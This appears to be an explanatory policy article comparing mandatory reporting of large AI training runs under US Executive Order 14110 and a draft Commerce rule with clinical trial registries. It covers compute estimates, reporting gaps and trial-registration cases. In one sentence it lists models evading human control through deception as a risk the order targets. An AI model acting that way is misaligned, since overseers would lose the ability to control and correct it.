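# Mandatory notification of large AI training runs compared with clinical trial registries

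## What is a training run, and what would it mean to register one?

A training run is the computation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and some governments now require notice of such runs, or of the models and companies behind them. Under a similar but older rule in medicine, researchers enter experiments on human subjects in a clinical trial registry before starting them, partly to bring to light trials that would otherwise stay hidden. The similarity raises the question of whether a duty to report can also reveal unreported frontier development, meaning work on the most capable AI models.

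### From data to model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, used in a fixed set of calculations. To train a language model, a developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the computer predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

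This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller, chosen datasets and applies reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs (such as a correct solution to a maths problem) and penalises bad ones. The term "training run" covers all of these stages.

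A training run has less clear boundaries than the term suggests. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, and often continue fine-tuning after release. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, warn that some developers could be moving to continuous training, where computation accumulates with no clear start or end. A registry can use the run as its unit of entry only if someone can say when each run began.

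### Operations, and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People easily confuse this total with the speed of the machines, which is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Several US reporting duties start at 10^26 operations, which would take about 530,000 such chips a week at top speed.

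Speed is a property of the computing cluster, the set of connected machines that can work on one run. Executive Order 14110, a US order of 2023 since revoked, covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second as well as runs above 10^26 operations. That speed is the combined top speed of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but real runs reach only 30–50% of top speed. At 40%, the cluster would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a cluster of 30,000 H100s would need about 98 days. Either cluster might also be used all year to answer users' questions with a finished model instead of training one. A list of clusters therefore shows who could perform a large run, but not whether anyone did.

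Some proposals for international agreements limit both quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. One of the four would prohibit runs above 10^27 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations per second.

### Estimating the total

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the standard kind of language model, training compute C follows from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

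C ≈ 6 × P × D

The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains the 6. Passing a token forward through the model takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error takes about twice as many, or 4, because it involves calculating how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer.

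Take a model with 400 billion parameters and a training text of 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26

So the run takes about 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but this is a small share of the total in large models. The formula also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for any one token. *Estimation*, an account by the research group Epoch AI of its methods, counts only the parameters in use. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training it on the same text would take a tenth as many operations, about 10^25.

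A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of the annex's examples, 370,000 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation give 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

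The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. The worked example exceeds the 10^26 threshold by less than 1%, so an honest developer working within that margin could place it on either side. Outsiders' estimates are less precise. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three even in the figures it labels "confident".

The total depends on which activities the rules count. The Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. Developers may leave out tests of the model, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and that measuring every fine-tuned variant is impractical. The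 1% figure is now dated. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited a post-training share of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

### Why compute became the trigger

A law aimed at powerful models needs a test that works before anyone knows what a given model can do. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released. But they can work out from a plan how much compute training will use, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Heim and Koessler favour using compute but call it a very crude proxy for risk, good for a first filter and little more.

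Companies have their own reasons to make the estimate early, since they have to reserve and pay for the chips. Erben and colleagues reconstruct what a developer knows at each stage, but caution that the timing varies between companies and that outsiders see little of it.

| Time | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate parameter count, the most compute it could have |
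| 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested in small experiments |
| Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed |
| First day | Actual use of the hardware |
| Completion, typically after 2–6 months | The exact total |

They favour notice when the developer commits the chips. By then the estimate is firm and the main expense is still to come.

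Compute is also concentrated among a few companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic hourly price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Only a few companies can perform frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That group is growing. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and the median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Both figures cover only publicly known models.

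Chips are also physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts them with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. An authority can count chips, a few firms dominate chip manufacturing, and a large cluster can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of US homes.

### Notification, registration, licensing

Notification is a duty to tell an authority about a planned or current activity. The developer does not need the authority's permission to start or continue.

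Registration collects such notices in a registry, a list with one entry per item and the same fields in every entry. The list can be public or confidential. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national registry for frontier models, with fields for parameter count, training compute, data, hardware, security and test results. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Those who failed to comply would pay a percentage of turnover, and businesses using a frontier model would have to check that it was registered. Entries would be due before public deployment, so a developer that never released a model to the public would not have to register it. A training run could be registered before it begins (prospective registration) or afterwards (retrospective registration).

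A licence is a permission that an authority can refuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND. Critics answer that licensing could shut out competitors, centralise power and let large firms capture their regulator. McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out of their registry to limit the burden on developers. Under a notification law, a developer who hides a run breaks the law only by failing to report it, whereas under a licensing law the run itself is an offence.

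Incident reporting starts when something goes wrong, so a training run without an incident produces no report, however large it is. Under the EU's AI rules, a "serious incident" includes the theft of a model's weights. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registries of drugs, devices and clinical trials, and separately collects reports of harm to patients.

### Why an authority might want to know before release

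A model can put the public at risk before its release, so a first registry entry at release may come too late. The weights of a finished model are files, and *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that someone can steal or leak them before the developer has deployed anything.

The developer can also use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats such use as a major source of both benefit and risk, and found hardly any governance of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers relying increasingly on their strongest models for AI research and engineering, while policymakers lack the information to assess the risks. A model could speed up the development of its successor before any authority knew the model existed.

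Registration could also give authorities time to prepare. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, before the 2023 order the US government typically learned of an advanced model when the company announced it publicly. An authority needs time to assemble people and equipment before it can test a model or warn network defenders about what it can do.

Erben and colleagues concede that an early notice is of limited use for judging risk, because the model does not exist yet. But it can record who is training, when, and on what scale, which are the facts that matter for finding out whether a run is missing from the list.

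### Informing and exposing

A registry of training runs could both inform the authority about developers who comply and expose those who do not. Erben and colleagues draw much the same distinction between checking the compute that a developer declares and finding runs that it never declared.

The authority learns about training runs through developers' filings. Even a dishonest filing gives it something to check. If the parameter formula and the hardware formula disagree by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would treat that as evidence of non-compliance, though honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If a developer files nothing, the authority has no figures to compare and can't tell from the list whether the developer trained a frontier model without reporting it or trained nothing.

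Exposing such a run is harder, and the comparison with clinical trials is about whether notification can do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify that developers had disclosed the relevant runs.

An undisclosed training run is not always a breach, because the law may not have required the developer to report it. To discover an undisclosed run and decide whether failing to report it was lawful, an authority needs evidence independent of the developer's own filings.

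## How does registration bring an unreported clinical trial to light?

Medicine has long had a similar problem with clinical trials, experiments that assign people to a treatment or other intervention and measure what happens to their health. Registration makes it easy to notice when a known trial has no results, but it is much harder to notice that a whole trial is missing.

### The original aim

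Medical editors and researchers wanted registries mainly because unfavourable results kept going unreported, and much less out of fear of secret experiments. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results in which its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). Researchers had linked the painkiller rofecoxib to heart attacks by 2000, but the main publication left out the findings on heart safety and the drug stayed on the market until 2004 (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018, *Registration of published randomized trials*).

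A trial registered in advance has a public entry even if its results are never published. Suppose a company registers ten trials of a drug and publishes the results of four. The entries for the other six list a planned number of participants and an expected end date, so anyone reviewing the drug can ask what happened to those trials. If the company had registered only the four it published, a reviewer would find four entries and four papers, and would have no reason to suspect that the other six existed.

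### From the first entry to a refusal

Before the first participant joins, the trial's sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) or its lead researcher submits an entry to a public registry. The entry describes the treatment, the participants, the planned size and the main outcome, and the trial receives a unique number that it keeps permanently. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry run by the US government, these numbers begin with NCT. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting trials, asks researchers to include the registry's name, the number and the date of registration in their paper.

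Several institutions can ask for a trial's registration number and refuse to proceed without it. Researchers go to an ethics committee for permission to start the trial, to a funder for money, to a journal to publish the results, and to a drug regulator for permission to sell the treatment. Because researchers come to them, these institutions don't have to search for hidden trials.

A rule set by medical journals changed behaviour most visibly. In September 2004, when registration was still largely voluntary, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) presented it as the solution to "selective awareness" of trials. The committee's 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Researchers with older trials had until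 13 September 2005 to register them. *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) explains that the committee allowed this because many ongoing trials had not been registered when they began.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty to register, which the FDA enforces. It covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices, except phase 1 trials, which are small first tests of safety. Sponsors have until 21 days after the first participant enrols to register, so a trial can comply with the law and still break the journals' rule. For most of these trials, sponsors must also submit results within a year of completion. A company that asks the FDA for permission to test or sell a product must certify that it has met the registry requirements.

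The penalties allowed by law look severe. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, lists a public notice of noncompliance, a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and the loss of federal grant money. If the sponsor does not correct the violation within 30 days of the notice, further fines can reach $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). At that rate, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million.

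Many countries keep their own registries, so a search of one could easily miss a trial. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore runs the International Clinical Trials Registry Platform, which combines entries from registries around the world in one searchable database. A WHO primary registry must meet standards including those for content, accessibility and unique numbering. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal editors accept 22 registries, 18 of them WHO primary registries. The WHO calls registration "a scientific, ethical and moral responsibility", but it has no power to fine a sponsor who fails to register a trial.

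### How many trials are missing?

Estimates of how many trials are registered depend heavily on where one looks for trials. Trinquart and colleagues pooled 40 studies, most of which had taken randomised trials (trials that assign treatments by chance) from published papers and then searched for their registry entries. Across 8,773 trials, the pooled share with an entry was 53%, but individual studies ranged from 21% to 100%, reflecting large differences between medical fields. Only 24 of the studies checked whether trials were registered before enrolment, and in those the share was 20%.

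Researchers were complying more over time. The share of trials registered at all rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015, and the share registered prospectively rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Both rates were much higher in a later sample. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) examined 362 trials that gastroenterology and liver journals published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 86% of them, and about 69% prospectively.

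Samples of published papers can't include a trial that nobody published. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from the files of ethics committees. Committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada gave the researchers access to the plans of randomised trials approved in 2016. The researchers excluded pilot and phase 1 trials and any that had never started, which left 347. They then searched the WHO platform, three individual registries and Google for registry entries, and also looked for published results.

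About eight and a half years after approval, 327 of the trials had a registry entry, and 294 of those had been registered before enrolment. Speich and colleagues found no entry for the remaining 20 trials (5.8%) and no publication for 18 of those 20. A reader who relied on registries and journals would not have learned of these 18 trials, but the ethics committees had them on file. The researchers caution that some of the 20 may never have recruited anyone, in which case 5.8% is too high.

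| Study | Source of the trials | Trials | Registered at all | Registered prospectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinquart and colleagues | 40 studies, mostly of published papers | 8,773 | 53% | 20% (24 studies, 5,529 trials) |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | Gastroenterology and liver journals, 2017–2021 | 362 | 86% | 69% |
| Speich and colleagues | Ethics committee files, four countries, 2016 | 347 | 94% | 85% |

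The samples in the table differ too much to show whether registration has steadily improved. Speich and colleagues made a fairer comparison with their own earlier study of trials approved in 2012, which used the same method. The share without an entry was 5.9% in 2012 and 5.8% in 2016. In Switzerland, *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* (Klatte, Sluka and colleagues, 2023) found about 9% without an entry in a sample also drawn from ethics committee files.

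Companies comply better than universities and hospitals. In the 2016 files, 2.8% of company-sponsored trials had no entry and another 5.0% had a late one. For other sponsors, the figures were 9.0% and 14.5%. This is probably because companies need a regulator's approval to sell anything, while an academic researcher may only need a journal to accept the paper.

### A rule that one journal applies and others ignore

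Under the editors' rule, academics who register a trial late should be unable to publish it in a good journal. Blanco and colleagues tested this with manuscripts submitted to *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal that follows the rule. They identified 176 trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that had not been prospectively registered in an accepted registry. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days. Another 23 were not registered at all, and 7 were in registries that the editors don't accept.

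By April 2025, journals had published 155 of the 176, or 88%. *The BMJ* published one after the researchers explained that an incorrect email address had delayed a registration they attempted on time. Of the 155, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same rule. Only 24 of the papers acknowledged the problem. The ICMJE has no way to check whether journals apply its recommendations, so a researcher turned away by one editor can try another journal.

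Asking researchers did not help much. From 2021, *The BMJ*'s submission form included an optional question on whether the trial was prospectively registered. Of the 72 research teams that answered it after registering late, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have honestly mistaken ethics approval for registration, or thought the 21 days allowed by US law also satisfied the journals. But a journal that relied on these answers would have treated most of the trials as prospectively registered.

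### Missing results and the FDA

US regulators have had more information about unreported trials when those trials were already registered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in a cohort study in *The Lancet*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 Act. Sponsors had submitted results for 64% of them, on time or late, and for 41% within the one-year limit. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be subject to the requirement had no results in the registry. That implies a reporting rate of about 70%, but the two analyses selected their trials differently, so the apparent improvement may not be real.

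Results missing from the registry sometimes appear elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but within five years researchers had reported results for 81% in some form, including papers and conference posters.

Outsiders can make such counts because each entry includes a completion date. Goldacre (2015) called for such audits in *How to Get All Trials Reported*. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford now runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials by name and sponsor. The institute does this because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The institute also compares the fines the US government could have imposed with those it has collected.

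The FDA first sends a Pre-Notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. It then reviews the case and may issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. It can fine the sponsor only after that notice. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists all 8 formal notices and no fines.

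The FDA has chosen to enforce the rules with restraint. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to send more notices, impose fines where appropriate and publish its Pre-Notices. The FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. It agreed to publish the Pre-Notices but, citing its discretion, rejected the call for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking for voluntary compliance. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, over unreported results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

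The FDA may also act against a sponsor who failed to register a trial. But each of the eight notices on its page is listed with an NCT number, so all eight concern registered trials. The 3,000 trials that prompted the March reminders were also registered. These checks are used to find missing results among registered trials, so they would not reveal an unregistered one.

### A late entry in China

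He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to disable a gene called CCR5, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. The first gene-edited babies, twin girls, were born in autumn 2018. China's clinical trial registry required an entry before the first participant joined. Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) found that the entry for this experiment gave a starting date of 7 March 2017. The entry was made on 8 November 2018, 20 months after that date.

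According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), the scientist registered the trial late because he wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires authors to register human trials before they submit a manuscript. He posted a description of the trial, its ethics approval and key genetic data. The registry rejected the application over problems with informed consent, research design and funding, but the record remained visible to the public.

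Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the documents and published a story on 25 November. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019) reprints it with comments. The documents described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them into women's uteruses, and the attached data included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado could not yet tell whether any of the pregnancies had led to a birth. Almost immediately, the scientist confirmed in online videos that twins had been born.

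The registry was only partly responsible for the disclosure. The Associated Press already had the manuscript, had shown it to at least three senior US researchers in confidence, and was preparing its own report. The scientist was also due to speak at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong that week and intended to publish eventually. Because of the registry entry, he no longer controlled the timing, and the disclosure probably came between a few days and several months earlier than it otherwise would have.

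Even so, people who knew about the project had not made it public. The Scientist covers several of them in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard of the plan before the pregnancies began and replied that it "was nuts".

Other safeguards had already failed. The scientist had not sought approval from national regulators, according to an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress. The university and the hospital named in the entry denied knowing about the experiment, and China's state news agency later referred to a "fake ethical review certificate". *Nature* stopped its review the day after the story appeared. In 2019 China sentenced the scientist to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024).

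If the entry had appeared on time, anyone reading the registry could have found the experiment in March 2017, well before the pregnancies. The requirement worked only because the researcher wanted a famous journal to publish his results. To build on that incentive, an expert panel later proposed that the WHO set up a registry for all gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers from unlisted projects.

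### No entry on St Kitts

Journalists had no such record of a trial run by Rational Vaccines, a US company. In 2016 it tested a live, weakened herpes virus as a vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. William Halford, a co-founder of the company and a researcher at Southern Illinois University, led the trial. Most participants were Americans who had flown in for the injections. Neither the FDA nor a US ethics board was monitoring their safety, and the government of St Kitts and Nevis later said nobody had told it about the trial.

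Kaiser Health News, a US news service, reported the trial's lack of oversight in August 2017. By then, the company had promoted the trial's results while raising money from investors. Journalists could start from that publicity and ask which ethics board and which regulator had approved the work. A search of the registries would have returned nothing, but this was evidence of a missing entry only because the company's own statements had shown that the trial took place.

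The usual gatekeepers had little power over the company at that stage because it had private money and an offshore site, and was not yet asking a regulator for permission to sell the vaccine. The missing entry may not have broken US registration law, which exempts phase 1 trials.

### Six conditions of detection

These cases and figures suggest six conditions for exposing an unregistered trial: a clear unit to register, a requirement to register before the trial starts, a public numbered record, gatekeepers, independent evidence, and an enforcer who compares that evidence with the record.

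Nobody can tell whether an entry is missing unless it is clear what must be registered. The journal editors define a clinical trial as any research project that prospectively assigns people to an intervention in order to study its relationship to a health outcome. The trial has a definite start, when the first participant enrols. Even with this definition, it can be unclear whether some studies count. Blanco and colleagues chose a sample so that half the trials were properly registered, but 15 of the 19 non-randomised trials in it were not. They suspect that some investigators did not think of such a study as a clinical trial.

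Trials have to be registered before they start because a researcher who has already seen disappointing results, or caused harm, can choose not to register. Early registration also gives an authority the chance to intervene before participants are harmed. Registered start dates need checking, since some researchers have changed them to make a late registration look prompt. Blanco and colleagues therefore took the enrolment date from the submitted manuscript.

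A public record lets people with no official role notice what officials overlook. If the Chinese registry had kept rejected applications confidential, Regalado would have found nothing there. The registration number also links the entry to the protocol, the paper and the regulator's file. When a protocol gave no number, Speich and colleagues had to search by title, acronym, population and treatment, and could not be fully certain that no entry existed.

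Gatekeepers such as regulators and journals give researchers a reason to register their trials. They are effective when they control something researchers can't easily get elsewhere, and when they check the registry entry themselves. A company can get US approval for a drug only from the FDA, but an author rejected by *The BMJ* can submit to hundreds of other journals.

Independent evidence shows that a trial took place even if nobody registered it. On St Kitts, this evidence came from the company's publicity, and in the study by Speich and colleagues, it came from ethics committee files. Such evidence also has gaps, and comparing the registry with ethics committee files will not reveal a trial if the researcher avoided both.

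Someone also has to compare the records and have the power to act on the result. The ethics committees held files on the 18 trials that were neither registered nor published, but it took a research team with special access to match them against the registries, more than eight years after approval. The team had no power to penalise the sponsors. The FDA does, but to penalise the sponsor of an unregistered trial, it would first need a list of trials from a source other than its own registry.

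## What did the federal government make developers report, and what became of it?

For just under a year, the US government required some AI companies to report very large training runs, including planned ones. President Biden introduced the requirement in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department first applied it through a survey, then drafted a permanent rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal.

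### What the order required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against such uses.

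These companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the companies had done in response.

Under a separate requirement, any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

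The order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose others. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could reach 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of capacity, a cluster with that top speed would complete a biological run of 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes.

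The general threshold was thought to exceed the compute used to train any model of the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calculated in a client note, *The AI Executive Order*, that the threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The firm also cited an official's remark that the threshold would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation.

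The thresholds were drafted a little loosely. Morrison Foerster noticed that they applied to "any model", while the reports concerned only dual-use foundation models. The firm thought this was probably because any model above a threshold would automatically count as dual-use. The thresholds also referred to a model that "was trained" with a certain amount of compute, although companies had to report training they had not yet begun.

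### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent out a mandatory survey. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the plan the same day at Stanford University. According to the news report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), she described a survey requiring companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model". The order was narrower, covering only models above the thresholds. The report also misstated the threshold, which is a total number of operations, as 10^26 operations per second.

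Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview quoted in Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Reports from known companies could serve that aim, but the survey was poorly suited to finding unknown developers, because the Bureau sent it to companies that officials had already identified as developing or planning such models.

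Such a company might not have broken the law. Section 4.2 of the order instructed the Secretary to require reports, so a developer that never received a survey could have argued that it was not yet required to report. Morrison Foerster, however, read the order as placing obligations directly on private companies.

The Department of Commerce has described the companies' answers only in general terms. In about October 2024, it listed the reporting duty among its achievements under the order and said that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. It did not give the number of companies, runs or clusters. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, adds that both major developers and providers of computing power answered. Commerce later called the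 exercise a pilot survey.

At least one outsider, a journalist, tried to see the reports by filing a Freedom of Information Act request for copies of everything companies had sent Commerce under section 4.2(a) (Holmes, 2024, *AI disclosures*). The request went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but a different part of Commerce ran the survey. An answer was due on 20 August 2024, and the request's public page lists it as awaiting a response. Even a prompt answer would probably have disclosed little, because the law behind the survey protects this kind of information as business secrets.

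### The quarterly rule

To keep the survey information current, the Bureau proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and invited comments until 11 October. A company would have to file a notice if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The Bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

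The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would have counted any organised group as a company, including a university or research centre. It would not have covered a foreign company training abroad, although the order had also directed Commerce to propose requiring US cloud providers to report large runs by foreign customers.

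In some ways the draft was more precise than the order. It made the training run itself the trigger for reporting, and defined a run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. One multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations. The draft also dropped the condition that a reportable cluster be in a single data centre, which made it harder for a developer with several sites to avoid reporting, but it raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

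The Bureau also specified in the draft how to rate a cluster's speed. Morrison Foerster had estimated that about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold, based on the data sheet's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The Bureau excluded the shortcut, which roughly halved the chip's rated speed, so a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the reporting threshold.

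The company was to notify the Bureau by email. The Bureau would then send detailed questions on the same subjects as the order, and the company would answer on a fixed timetable.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Notice of runs and clusters planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| Correction of an incomplete filing | Within 14 days |
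| Answers to follow-up questions | Within 7 days, unless the Bureau allows longer |
| Confirmation of no activity | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a notice |

These reports would have been confidential because the Defense Production Act, which the Bureau relied on, prohibits publishing information collected this way unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. A reporter with no official role found the clinical trial registry entry for the gene-edited babies in China, but no journalist, researcher or rival company could have searched this list.

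The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It had already held the survey answers for months, so such a wide range is odd. A lower bound of zero is also hard to reconcile with the statement a month later that companies had reported clusters capable of such training, unless those clusters were below the formal threshold. The Bureau may have wanted to avoid revealing how many companies had reported.

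### A run shorter than a quarter

Quarterly filing sounds frequent, but a large cluster can complete a reportable run between two filing dates. Take a cluster exactly at the threshold, working at 40% of its top speed:

10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Suppose a company starts such a run on 20 April, five days after a filing date, and finishes it on 19 May. If companies had to report only what they had done in the previous quarter, the Bureau would first hear of the run on 15 July, 57 days after it ended. By then the company could have used the model internally or released it.

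The six-month look-ahead was meant to prevent this by requiring the equivalent of prospective registration in clinical trials. A company that already planned the run on 15 April would have to include it in that day's notice, before training began. If the plan was firm enough by January, the run would also belong in the 15 January notice, which covered activities up to 15 July.

The details would still arrive late. If the Bureau sent its questions on the day of the April notice, the company would have until 15 May to answer. The run would then be on its 25th day out of 29, too late for the Bureau to suggest better protection of the training process. A cluster five times as fast would finish the run in about six days, before even an answer to a follow-up question was due.

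Late decisions also leave a gap. A company that decided on a run on 20 April, started it on 1 May and finished by the end of the month would have had nothing to declare on 15 April. This should be rare among honest developers, who usually reserve chips and settle a model's approximate size months ahead. But a dishonest developer could claim to have decided late, and the Bureau would have to prove what the company intended on the reporting date.

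The July notice might not have had to mention the completed run. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers to both planned activities and those that took place during the quarter, but the clause that sets out what a notice must identify mentions only activities planned for the following six months. A final version could have fixed this with a few words.

### Why a missing notice would not show

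A company that had filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would have to confirm this to the Bureau by email every quarter for seven quarters. If it first reported a run in April 2025, it would send confirmations from July 2025 to January 2027. The Bureau would easily notice a missing email during that time because it would know which companies to expect one from.

A developer that had never filed would owe no such confirmation. If a second company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and told nobody, the Bureau would receive nothing from it in April or July. The Bureau would also receive nothing from businesses that were not training frontier models, so the lack of a report would not reveal the hidden run, just as a trial registry does not reveal an unregistered drug trial.

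Requiring confirmations from everyone would be absurd, since the rule applied in principle to every US citizen. The Bureau could have required them from a narrower group, such as all owners of large clusters or all buyers of a certain number of chips. But it would have needed to know who they were, and its list of clusters depended on reports from the owners.

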